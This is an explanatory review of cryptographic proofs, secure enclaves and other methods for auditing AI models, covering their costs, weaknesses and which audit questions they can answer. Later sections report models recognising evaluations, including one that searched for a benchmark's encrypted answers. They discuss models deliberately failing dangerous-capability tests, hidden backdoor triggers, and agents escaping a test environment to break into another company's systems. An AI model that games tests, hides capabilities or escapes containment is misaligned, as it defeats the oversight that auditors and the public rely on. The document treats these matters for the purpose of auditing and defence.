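Even so, ZkAudit can cost far less than training under multiparty computation. For one small image classifier, the paper estimates that the proofs would cost $2,417, while sending the data alone would cost $475,234 in a multiparty system that assumes semi-honest parties.

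Like any proof of training, ZkAudit takes the committed data as given, so an auditor would also need evidence that the developer prepared them correctly.

### Kaizen and small adapters

Kaizen, another system from 2024, proves full steps of gradient descent for VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million parameters. According to *zkLLMPoT*, each step takes 882 seconds to prove, so proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 102 days.

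Developers often adapt a language model to a new task by fine-tuning only a small adapter, which leaves less to prove. The usual method, LoRA, keeps each large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the updates of such training, and keep both the weights and the data secret. They report experiments on open LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters. The adapter makes the commitments to new weights much smaller, but the backward pass still has to carry the error through the whole network. By the count of matrix products above, the proof avoids only about a third of the work in each step, so the total work still grows with the number of steps.

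*ZKLoRA*, by Roy, Potash and Villagra, has almost the same name but a different purpose. It lets an adapter's developer prove that the adapter works with a particular base model before handing it over. Checking the proof takes one to two seconds per adapter module, but the proof doesn't show how the adapter was trained.

### What zkLLMPoT proves

*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) describes its method as a proof of training for large language models, but the method proves a model's score on a set of texts, not any training step. The auditor first fixes a measure and an acceptable range. After the developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses the texts, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them.

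The usual measure is the loss, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next. If it gives two such words probabilities of 50% and 25%, the total loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.25, or about 2.08. In published results that the paper cites, fine-tuning on biomedical text cut the average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who required a loss below 1.1 could tell the fine-tuned model from the original. A model that reached 0.99 by training on stolen patient records would also pass, as would a copy of a competitor's model.

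The auditor can also ask for the model's loss on a particular text. An unusually low loss suggests that the model memorised the text during training. A normal loss doesn't show that the text was missing from the training data, because models don't memorise all of their training data.

A proof that leaves out the training is much faster to produce. For a text of 512 tokens, the paper reports 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on one Nvidia A100. These figures are sums of separate measurements for each kind of operation on artificial inputs, so a complete proof could take longer. At 131 seconds per text, proving only the forward passes for 10,000 training texts would take about 15 days.

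### Signed datasets

A proof of training starts from whatever data the developer committed to, so an outside party has to vouch for the data. In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority such as a hospital does this by signing a hash tree of its records. The developer fine-tunes a public or private base model on the records and commits to the differences between the old and new weights. It then derives a random-looking list of numbers from secrets tied to the signed dataset, multiplies each number by the matching weight difference and adds up the products. If the differences are 2, −1 and 3 and the list is 4, 5 and 1, the sum is 8 − 5 + 3 = 6. The developer proves that the signature is valid and that it calculated the differences and the sum correctly.

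Namazi and colleagues report that each proof takes less than a second and claim that it shows the model learned from the signed data. But none of the relations they prove contains a training step. A developer who had trained on other records and got differences of 1, 1 and 1 could calculate a sum of 10 in the same way, and the proof would be just as valid. The protocol shows that the developer holds a signed dataset and has committed to two sets of weights. Linking the dataset to the weights would still require a proof of the training steps, which could start from the signed hash tree.

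### Proofs of private training

Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the model. At each step, the developer caps each record's influence and adds random noise to the update. This gives a numerical bound on how much more likely training is to produce any given model when a particular record is in the data.

Confidential-DPproof, a 2024 system by Shamsabadi and colleagues, lets a developer prove that it trained a model with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) without revealing the data or the weights. *zkLLMPoT* reports that the proof takes about 100 hours for a simple model with 41,000 parameters. The auditor has to stay online throughout, and nobody else can check the result afterwards.

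A correct proof of this kind can still overstate patients' privacy, because the bound applies to each record rather than each patient. Suppose the certified bound is that one record makes a given model at most twice as likely. A patient with three records could then make it up to eight times as likely. Someone might have three records by accident, after visiting the same clinic three times, but a developer who alone chose the data could also allow repeated records deliberately, because weaker privacy usually means a more accurate model. The proof would be valid in both cases, since the developer followed the procedure.

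Drawing fresh questions after the commitment works for exams but not for training data, because the developer has to supply that data itself. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their record with their own key. The developer would then prove that every record carries a valid signature and that no two records come from the same person. Luck and colleagues leave an efficient and secure version to future work. Someone independent would also have to ensure that each person has only one key, or the developer could invent people.

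### Can proofs reach the largest training runs?

Researchers building these systems disagree about how far proofs of training can scale. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* expects folding, a way of merging proofs of repeated calculations, to cut costs by a factor of ten or more. Folding suits training because every step has the same form, but the researchers had not implemented it. *zkLLMPoT* calls proving every backward pass of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

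FlashProve proves only inference, and takes at least about 72 times the normal GPU time. If training had the same overhead, a company that trained a model for three months on 10,000 GPUs would need those GPUs for another 18 years to prove it. Even if the overhead were ten times lower, the proof would take nearly two years. The real overhead would probably be higher, because training needs more precision than the 4-bit weights in FlashProve's test.

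Shavit also considers zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at this scale. In Shavit's proposal for monitoring large training runs, which Ansari summarises, chips would save snapshots of the weights during training and record their hashes. The developer and the inspector would then agree on a neutral computer cluster they both trust, where the inspector could check the records, for example by repeating parts of the run. Repeating 1% of the run would take about 1% of the original computing time.

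The developer would have to put its weights and data into that cluster. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* argues that trusted third parties are rarely practical, because they need rare expertise, strong security and access to trade secrets, and few are acceptable to both sides. Two governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty might find it worth building such a cluster together, but a start-up and a health regulator probably would not.

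Checking a random 1% of the training run also gives weaker protection than checking 1% of customers' answers, because a developer needs only one false step to replace the weights with those of another model. A 1% sample would miss that step 99% of the time, whether the inspector repeats the sampled steps or asks for proofs of them. The inspector would also have to examine every place where the weights changed unusually fast, but a patient developer could spread the replacement over many steps. Ansari considers proof of training plausible but says it has no working prototypes at the scale regulators care about, and reports that Shavit also leaves secure and efficient protocols to future work.

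## Checking what an accepted proof leaves unproved

Suppose the medical model has passed its exam, and a hospital's verification program accepts the proof for one of its answers. The proof supports a much narrower claim than the hospital might assume. The hospital might take it to mean that a large, well-tested model wrote the answer and that a doctor can safely act on it. The hospital or its auditor should find out what the proof does establish before relying on it.

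### Reading the statement

A verification program accepts a proof if it matches a public statement. If the developer's software fills in that statement, the hospital may be checking something other than the answer on its screen. In Sable, the client therefore takes the model's commitment from the register, chooses its own random number and converts the text into tokens itself. The proof covers token numbers, not letters, so a developer who did the conversion could display "400 mg" and prove the tokens for "40 mg".

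The client must also see the model's full input. Solberg requires the whole sequence, including any system prompt, because a proof about a sequence that begins with hidden instructions proves a different statement. Song's system allows a hidden prompt and proves that it is the committed one, but the hospital still does not know what instructions it contains.

Sable's security proof assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this if the weights are public, but if they are secret, a developer could commit to weights of 10,000. A sum of 32,768 products could then reach about 42 billion and wrap around the modulus of 2.1 billion, so the proven result could differ from the true one. Solberg suggests that the developer of a secret model prove once per release that the weights are in range.

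A valid proof under a declared architecture also does not show that the answer required a model that large. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li) calls this a gap in assurance, not a flaw in the proofs' soundness.

### Tools, retrieval and filters

A doctor asks a model for the maximum dose of a drug. The model looks it up in a database that wrongly lists 4,000 mg instead of 400 mg, and gives the doctor the wrong number. The proof is still valid, because the committed model does reply this way after reading that entry. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee. The first version also excludes text that other models write, such as a summary of the model's reasoning or a shortened version of a long conversation. Like filters, these models would need their own commitments and proofs.

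The database operator could sign each entry, and the developer could prove that the text the model read carries a valid signature. This would stop the developer from inserting a false entry, but a signed entry can still be wrong or out of date. If the retrieved text contains patient records, the statement should include a commitment to the text instead of the text itself. The regulator should also run the exam with the same tools hospitals use, since a model's score without its database is a poor guide to answers that depend on it.

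### How hard it is to forge a proof

Builders usually express the strength of a proof system in bits. Sable has 103 bits of security, so each attempt to forge a proof succeeds with a probability of at most about 2⁻¹⁰³. The risk grows with the number of attempts. A cheater who made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have at most a 2⁻³⁹ chance of success, or about 1 in 550 billion. Making that many would take a thousand machines about seven months at a billion attempts per second each. With only 60 bits of security, the same cheater would probably succeed.

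Song states the bound differently, as a chance of at most 2⁻⁴⁰ after all 2⁶⁴ attempts. This corresponds to 104 bits per attempt, so an auditor who compared Sable's "103" with Song's "40" would wrongly think that Sable was far harder to fool. (What Song's system guarantees is weaker for another reason, the large share of incorrect computation it tolerates.)

Speed and security figures should also come from the same settings. Song's 450-second proof for Qwen3-0.6B used a weaker setting that takes its random choices from an outside source. That setting gives a cheating prover up to a 2⁻²⁰ chance of success, about one in a million, after about a billion attempts, which is roughly 50 bits of security per attempt.

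Solberg's calculation assumes that the hash function generating the challenges behaves like a source of random numbers. Sable uses the core of BLAKE3, a well-known hash function, in a sequence that Solberg designed to reduce the computation needed for each of the roughly one million challenges in a proof. Solberg argues that this is as safe as a standard mode, but a reviewer has to check that argument as well as BLAKE3.

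How messages enter the hash also matters. Sable hashes each message with its length in front. Without the lengths, a developer who sent 12 and then 3 would get the same challenge as one who sent 1 and then 23. In 2022, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that several open-source proof libraries left public values out of the hash, which allowed cheaters to forge proofs.

In systems with a trusted setup, the parameters can be wrong even if everyone who created them was honest. The cryptocurrency Zcash, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments, launched in 2016 with public parameters that included values that did not belong there. Anyone who understood the mistake could have created money undetected. The mistake came from the research paper whose method Zcash followed, and nobody reported it until 2018. Systems without a trusted setup, such as Sable and ZK-DeepSeek, avoid this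 risk, but their designs can contain other mistakes.

Outsiders can look for such mistakes only if the builder publishes the protocol and the code, which the company Attestable had not done by November 2026. FlashProve, Sable and Song's system are public, but their reports all date from November 2026, so reviewers have had little time to examine them. Song's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher.

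### Mistakes in circuits

A strong proof system can still prove the wrong thing if a programmer leaves out a condition. To mark an exam answer, the proof system checked two equations, m = d × u and d × (1 − m) = 0. Here d is the difference between the model's answer and the correct one, u is a number the developer chooses, and m is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. If the programmer forgets the second equation, the developer can choose u = 0 for an answer with d = 2, which gives m = 0, and the wrong answer is marked correct.

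The developer could turn every wrong answer into a right one this way. Honest proofs would still pass, so ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake. Tornado Cash, a service for anonymous payments, had a similar bug in 2019. Its circuit computed a hash but did not force the prover to use the result, so anyone could have withdrawn money they had never deposited. Tornado Cash's developers exploited the bug themselves to move users' money to safety.

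One remedy is to prove that each part of a circuit has only one possible output, as Solberg does for Sable's constraints. The faulty marking circuit would fail such a check, because the same wrong answer gets a mark of 0 when u = 0 and a mark of 1 when u = 51. Testers can also write provers that try to cheat, and Song's prototype passed all 14 such tests. But Solberg's argument covers the constraints as the paper describes them, which may differ from the code, and the tests cover only the cheats that testers thought of.

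### Verifiers with machine-checked proofs

The verifier is also a program, and if it accepts false proofs, the audit is worthless. FlashProve tries to rule this out with Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program called the kernel checks step by step. The paper proves in Lean that the protocol is sound, that it hides the weights, and that honest proofs pass.

Help Net Security reports that FlashProve comes with two verifiers. The team proved that the first, written in Lean, accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. Because it is slow, there is also a fast C++ verifier for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but a forger would look for an unusual input that the C++ verifier mishandles and the tests missed. A regulator could guard against this by running the Lean verifier on the proofs that decide the exam and using the C++ verifier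 for routine checks on hospitals' answers.

Nobody has formally verified the prover. This matters less for soundness, because if the prover makes a mistake, a correct verifier should reject the result. But the prover also generates the random numbers that hide the weights. If a bug made it reuse them, its proofs could still pass while leaking information about the weights. The developer bears that risk, so it has the stronger reason to review the prover's code.

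FlashProve warns that its paper, its Lean protocol and the code that runs may not match. Someone has to read the Lean statements to find out, and FlashProve supplies an interactive visualiser for this. A small slip in a statement could make a correct proof useless. Suppose the theorem states only that whenever the verifier accepts, some set of weights gives the answer. Lean's kernel would accept a proof of this, but almost any answer comes from some set of weights. The theorem should also require the weights to match the commitment.

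Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, describes using an AI model to write Lean proofs for a compiler from the company Succinct that adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems. The compiler relies on thirty pages of new arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed. Dalal found strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions but does not consider the exercise a substitute for thorough peer review.

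Reviewers should also look at the axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Every theorem that uses an axiom depends on that axiom being true, and a contradictory axiom could be used to prove anything. The Ethereum Foundation counted four explicit axioms in the Lean proofs for SP1, Succinct's system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly. One assumes that a feature of the simulated processor is switched off. Song's Lean files use only the standard axioms and contain no unfinished proofs. The paper also labels each claim as machine-checked, proved on paper, assumed, measured, estimated or open, so an auditor can quickly see that the newest prover's secrecy is still an open question.

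*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) addresses the gap between formal protocols and running code. It describes tools that translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI systems write proofs that the code matches a formal specification. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI cannot make a false theorem pass. The pipeline does not apply directly to FlashProve's fast verifier, which is written in C++, and people still have to check that the specification describes what the auditor needs.

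### What answers and scores reveal

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights, but the answer or score it certifies depends on them and so can reveal information about them. The table shows the most information that each kind of result could reveal in the 200-question medical exam, for a model with the 152,064-token vocabulary of Qwen2.5-32B.

| Result the auditor receives | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
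| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| Number of wrong answers | 7.7 bits |
| The letter chosen for each question | 400 bits |
| Scores for every possible next token, 16 bits each | 487 million bits |

The weights of such a model, at 8 bits each, total about 256 billion bits, so a single verdict reveals almost nothing about them. Repeated verdicts reveal more. If the regulator could rerun the exam with a new pass mark each time, it could check whether the model made at most 100 mistakes, then at most 50 or 150 depending on the result, and so on. Eight verdicts would reveal the exact number of mistakes.

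Token scores are especially revealing. Qwen2.5-32B calculates all 152,064 scores by multiplying a list of only 5,120 numbers by one weight matrix. Someone who collected the scores at slightly more than 5,120 positions would find that the later sets of scores were linear combinations of the earlier ones, apart from rounding errors. This would reveal the model's width and a good deal about that matrix.

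The developer can limit what audits reveal about the model by publishing only a verdict and by agreeing on a maximum number of audits and questions. The limit has to cover all auditors together, because they can pool their results. The two sides also have to fix the audit predicate in advance, because even a one-bit verdict can reveal private information, such as whether the first weight is positive.

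These limits also restrict the auditor. An auditor who sees only a verdict cannot tell whether the model's mistakes were trivial or dangerous. Ruling out a 0.1% failure rate takes about 4,600 samples, so an auditor allowed fewer questions than that cannot run the test. If the model also has a public API, competitors can collect its answers there regardless of the audit agreement.

The architecture is usually public. FlashProve hides only the weights, as Infobae notes. Song wants to hide the number of layers, the width and whether the model is a mixture of experts, but the current version still reveals the rough dimensions of dense models. Hiding them would require padding every proof to a common size, which would mean extra work for the developer of a small model.

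Proving several requests together can also expose customers' data. Anyone who checks a batched Sable proof needs all the prompts and replies in the batch, so a hospital checking a proof would see another hospital's questions if they shared a batch. Solberg therefore advises against mixing different customers' requests.

### What proving times reveal

Some provers, including zkGPT's, save time by skipping multiplications by zero, so a run that produces many zeros takes less time to prove. An auditor who chose the questions and timed the proofs could learn which questions produced more zeros inside the network, information that zero knowledge is supposed to hide.

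The developer can remove much of the signal by delivering proofs on a schedule, for example all of them at nine the next morning. The delay matters little in an exam, but a doctor who wants a proof before acting on an answer would have to wait. The schedule also has to leave enough time for the slowest proof, because a late proof reveals something too.

Missing proofs also leak information, and Song argues that even very rare failures reveal something to a person who sends enough requests. Song's target is at most one failure in about a million responses, including responses to prompts written to cause failures. This slows the leak but does not stop it.

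### Inputs that nobody tested

Even if the regulator draws the questions after the commitment, as Luck and colleagues propose, the exam can miss behaviour that only unusual inputs trigger. For example, someone could have trained the model to behave differently after a certain phrase. Qwen2.5's vocabulary allows about 3.5 quadrillion phrases of three tokens, and 10,000 exam questions would almost certainly not contain the right one. More random questions would not help much. A proof of training, which the regulator could ask for, would reveal the phrase only if someone also searched the training data for it.

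### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave several models a mix of prompts and conversations from tests and from real use. The probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test item as more test-like than a random real one was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.92 for the human baseline. In 2026, Blockchain News reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had identified a benchmark as a test and looked for its encrypted answers. This secondhand account of one incident does not show how often models do this.

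A model that recognised a test for knowledge of biological weapons could pass by giving wrong answers on purpose. The developer's proof would still be valid, since the committed weights gave those answers. The test might then show only how the model behaves when tested, while it behaved differently for hospitals and other customers.

The auditor can reduce the risk by grading the stored customer answers that it already checks at random. The model could not have recognised these questions as a test, because the auditor selected them only after the model had answered. This works for checking fairness and for finding harmful replies to ordinary questions. But requests for help with biological weapons are rare in a hospital's traffic, so the auditor has to write its own and cannot be sure that they look real to the model.

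An auditor could, in principle, also ask for a proof about the model's activations. If someone had trained a small classifier to detect when the model recognises that it is being tested, the developer could prove that the classifier's score stayed below a limit on every exam question. This would add little work to the proof of the model's run. But training the classifier requires access to the activations, which the developer controls. A developer who knew the classifier could also train the model to recognise tests without triggering the classifier.

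## Which audit questions can be answered today

A regulator can rely on cryptography to answer an audit question if someone has built a system that handles models of the right size, hides the weights and withstands a developer who cheats. Few questions about large language models have such a system. Secure enclaves can answer more of these questions, but only for an auditor who trusts the hardware. The table lists seven questions, roughly from easiest to hardest.

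| Audit question | Cryptography alone | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Is a small classifier accurate or fair? | Yes | Yes |
| Do customers get the model that the auditor tested? | Yes for some language models, if the developer serves an integer version | Yes, if the service also runs in an enclave |
| What does the model score on public short-answer questions? | Yes, for the same language models | Yes |
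| What does it score on secret questions? | Only for small language models, if the developer follows the protocol | Yes |
| How does it behave in long agent tasks? | No | Partly, because the agent's tools lie outside |
| What do its activations, gradients or fine-tuned copies show? | Not for large models | In principle, if the developer approves the code |
| Does it lack a dangerous capability? | No | No |

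### Small classifiers

A bank or an employer can already prove that a small classifier keeps its errors or the gap between groups within a limit, as long as it commits to the model before the auditor draws the test cases. Proofs for such networks are quick; noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a small network that takes 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove, although the original source does not give its dimensions.

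An auditor seems to lose little by seeing only a classifier's outputs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors, varying how much of the audited model these networks could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, more queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than access to the hidden layers did. The audited classifiers had only five inputs and were trained on synthetic data, so the result may not carry over to a real classifier such as a résumé screener.

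In another task, the developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input, and the auditor had to spot the false reports. Access to the hidden layers was decisive. A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem without giving the auditor that access, because the developer cannot produce a valid proof for an output that the committed model did not give on the auditor's input.

### Whether customers get the tested model

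For a large mixture-of-experts model with secret weights, FlashProve can answer this question if the texts are short and the developer serves the integer version. Infobae reports that Anthropic sees this as one of four uses for the system, since independent evaluators could confirm that the public gets the model they tested. But according to UA.News, no laboratory plans to deploy it, and developers of closed dense models have no comparable system with public code.

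The check is easier if the weights are public, for example when a hosting company sells access to an open model. The developer can then use Sable, because the weights don't need to be hidden. Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model costs 6.4 cents. The 459 random checks that detect a 1% substitution rate would cost about $29, although the host would also have to serve the integer version of the model.

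### Ten thousand short answers

A short-answer exam on public questions suits FlashProve, which by default checks one token per text. Nobody seems to have published such an exam yet. Solberg notes that FlashProve was not tested on a task benchmark, so an auditor would not know in advance how much accuracy the integer version of Maverick loses. Proofs for small language models do not need a GPU. zkGPT proves a run of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a CPU, so 10,000 answers would take about 61 hours.

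If the questions are secret, the auditor needs homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation. The table compares the same number of questions under each method, with one output token per question.

| System | Method | Model | Tokens per question | Hardware | Time for 10,000 answers | Data to send |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Zero-knowledge proof | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | One H100 | 26 hours, plus 47 hours of checking on 24 CPU threads | 188 GB |
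| TurboFHE | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | 128 | One H100 | 11 days | Up to 4 TB |
| Themis | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | 128 | One H100 | 42 days | Up to 4 TB |
| PUMA | Multiparty computation | LLaMA-7B | 8 | Three servers with 128 virtual CPU cores each | 35 days | 18 TB |

The FlashProve row assumes the speed that Help Net Security reports. The times for the two encrypted runs come from You and colleagues and from Fan and colleagues, and the traffic figures for both runs assume Cerium's ciphertext sizes. For multiparty computation, *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports around five minutes per generated token.

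The times alone are a poor way to rank the systems. Maverick has about 50 times as many parameters as the other models and uses about twice as many for each token. PUMA's texts are only eight tokens long, or about six words, so a real exam would take longer than 35 days with PUMA. TurboFHE and FlashProve used the same type of GPU, so multiplying tokens by active parameters gives a rough comparison. By this measure, FlashProve does about 170 times as much work per second as TurboFHE.

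FlashProve also shows the developer every question, while the other three systems hide them, but only FlashProve withstands a developer who cheats. Mosformer guards against a cheating server, but its builders tested it only on far smaller models. An auditor can finish a secret exam sooner by renting more machines, because the questions are independent, but this does not make the answers more trustworthy.

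### Enclaves as the practical alternative

An auditor with secret questions for a large model will therefore probably consider a secure enclave first. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying private data. The institute supplied biology questions and the code for running them, Anthropic supplied the model, and an enclave held all three.

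Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and the institute could not see the weights. The enclave issued certificates that it had run only code both sides had approved. Once the model and the questions were in place, the evaluation took less than two hours. The model was GPT-2 and the questions were public, so no real secrets were at stake. Beers and Toner regard the basic research problems as solved but write that the largest models will require significant engineering work.

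*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this arrangement to the service that customers use. An enclave runs the auditor's code on the model and publishes the score in a public log, together with hashes of the model, the code and the questions. When a hospital later sends a prompt, another enclave loads the model, checks its hash against the log and signs the reply. The hospital then knows that the reply came from the audited model, provided that the enclave works as intended.

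One prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. Researchers tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the prototype with ordinary machines.

| | Enclave on a CPU | Ordinary CPU | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

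The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU and nearly 50 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's abstract compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. The GPU scored better because it ran the model at higher precision and with a different context size.

Most of the overhead comes from running a language model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave with a GPU could reduce it to about five times. An ordinary run of Maverick on 10,000 questions of 1,024 tokens takes about 22 GPU-minutes, so if that estimate held for Maverick, the run would take under two GPU-hours instead of 26. But Maverick needs several GPUs, and in 2025 GPU enclaves could not combine them. The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed that commercial models can now run in enclaves.

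An enclave can run the original floating-point model, so there is no fidelity gap. It also handles random sampling, long texts and filters, none of which FlashProve covers. Developers have their own reasons to improve enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on tools to protect its model weights and its users' data.

### What can go wrong with the hardware

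With attestation, the auditor has to trust the chip maker's root keys, the firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, such as timing differences that reveal secrets. Song adds that attestation ties an audit to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves, including one that makes two memory addresses lead to the same data. An attestation includes a fingerprint of the software, so customers can reject a version once someone has reported a weakness in it.

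A broken enclave can do more damage than a broken proof system. If someone finds a way to forge proofs, the verdict can no longer be trusted, but the weights remain on the developer's machines. An enclave holds both the weights and the secret questions, so an attacker who breaks into it could steal both and falsify the score.

Running the exam on enclaves from two different makers makes a falsified score less likely but a leak more likely, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each enclave has a 10% chance of being vulnerable, independently of the other. An attacker could falsify both results only if both enclaves were vulnerable, which has a 1% probability. But the probability that at least one is vulnerable, and so could leak the weights and the questions, rises from 10% to 19%.

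Enclaves also do not give the auditor a right to test. In OpenMined's arrangements so far, the model's owner can refuse any question. Beers and Toner suggest legislation that requires companies to allow important research they would rather decline.

### Combining enclaves with proofs

An auditor who does not fully trust the hardware can check a random sample of the enclave's answers with zero-knowledge proofs:

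1. The developer commits to the integer version of the model, and the enclave runs that version on 10,000 secret questions.
2. The auditor collects all the answers, then picks 459 at random and shows the developer those questions.
3. The developer proves what the committed model answers, and the auditor compares this with the enclave's answers.

As with customers' answers, 459 checks have a 99% chance of exposing falsification if 1% of the answers are false. The auditor would have to retire those 459 questions, or 4.6% of the total. Falsifying less than 1% of the answers would change the score by less than one percentage point, so the auditor can require the model to pass by at least that margin. The proofs protect only the verdict, because they cannot stop a broken enclave from leaking the questions or the weights.

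An enclave can also help with converting the original model, a step that proofs do not cover. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, an enclave can compress the model itself and publish an attestation linking the hashes of the two versions. An auditor could use the same approach to confirm that the integer version came from the model the developer normally serves, even though the weights are secret. The attestation would not show that the two versions behave alike, so the enclave should also run both on the same prompts and publish how often they disagree.

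### Long agent tasks

An agent works in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser and reading their output. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), who built zkAgent, point out that existing proof systems cover only the model's calculation in a single run. A dishonest provider could therefore invent a tool's output and so influence everything the agent does next.

Text length is a smaller obstacle. If the transcript only ever grows, one run over the finished text covers all the steps. Sable takes 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B. If it kept that speed on longer texts, a 100,000-token transcript would take about 40 minutes on one GPU, and 100 such tasks just under three days. But Sable suits only open models, and Solberg has not tested it on texts that long.

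Verifying the agent's surroundings would be harder, because someone trustworthy would have to sign every web page and program output the agent read, and the agent's log would have to be complete.

Current practice is far from such an audit. In a recent incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues write that the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. With a commitment and proofs, the investigators might have confirmed which model wrote the logged messages, but they would still have depended on OpenAI for the log.

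### Activations, gradients and fine-tuning

Tlaie and Farrell sort evaluation methods by the access they require. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies, needs only prompts and replies, but other tests need more. To interpret what happens inside a model, evaluators may need a layer's activations, which they can break down into recognisable features or shift in a chosen direction to see how the model's behaviour changes. They can use gradients to look for hidden triggers, and they can fine-tune a copy of the model to find out how easily someone could undo its safety training.

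Tests on activations are the easiest of these to add to a proof. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the last hidden layer improved detection most, and access to further layers added little. On kinds of lie that were not in the training data, more access did not always help. As with a classifier for test recognition, the auditor would first need activations to train such a detector.

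Auditing fine-tuning or gradients requires a proof of the backward pass, which FlashProve cannot produce. If it could, proving 100 fine-tuning steps with 32 texts each would take about as much work as the 10,000-question exam, or roughly a day on one GPU. Gradients depend directly on the weights, so an auditor who sees many of them can learn a great deal about the model.

An auditor could search for a hidden trigger in an enclave instead of inside a proof. If the search found a phrase that made the model misbehave, the auditor could ask the developer for an ordinary proof of the model's reply to that phrase. If it found nothing, the auditor would have to rely on the enclave and on the quality of the search. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's premises but consider that infeasible for now.

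### Absence of a dangerous capability

A proof system can only prove statements for which the developer has evidence, so it is much easier to prove that a model can do something dangerous than that it cannot. For example, a single prompt and the model's reply are enough to show that the model can explain how to make a particular toxin. Nobody knows of comparably short evidence that no prompt would produce such an explanation, and there are far too many prompts to try them all.

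The developer can still prove narrower claims. It can show that the committed model scored below a limit on a set of dangerous questions, or that it gave no harmful replies to 4,600 random prompts. Neither proof rules out that the model recognised the test and hid its ability, or shows how the model will behave if someone fine-tunes it afterwards. Access to the model's internals would help find a hidden capability, as Tlaie and Farrell argue, but a detector can miss it by looking for the wrong thing. Goyal and colleagues cite a benchmark on which existing lie detectors consistently missed certain kinds of lie.

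A regulator that needs assurance about a model's biological weapons capability should treat a cryptographic proof as evidence that a particular test was run and gave a particular result. Experts still have to judge how hard the testers tried to get the model to show that capability.

### Waiting or starting now

People who work on audits also see most of the hard questions as unsolved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance, ranging from lower levels where auditors rely heavily on information from the company to a highest level where they can rule out any significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, for developers of the most capable models generally, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational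 reasons, and call for research funding and pilot audits.

A proof of inference rules out one deception, the use of different weights to produce the answers. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine information security, internal use of models and how companies make safety decisions, but a proof of inference provides no evidence about these. They warn that auditors who test a model in isolation can reach the wrong conclusions about the company's risks.

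*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people use models after training. The technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial use, but Ansari found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Researchers have not settled on one approach. Topics at a one-day meeting on verifying AI development included confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation, analog sensors and formal verification (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

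There are good reasons to wait before requiring proofs for large models. Reviewers have had only weeks to examine the leading systems, and these are improving so fast that a law written around one could soon be out of date. Auditors may also get more from a larger budget for test questions than from proofs. In the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues found that extra data and computing power could make up for limited access to the model.

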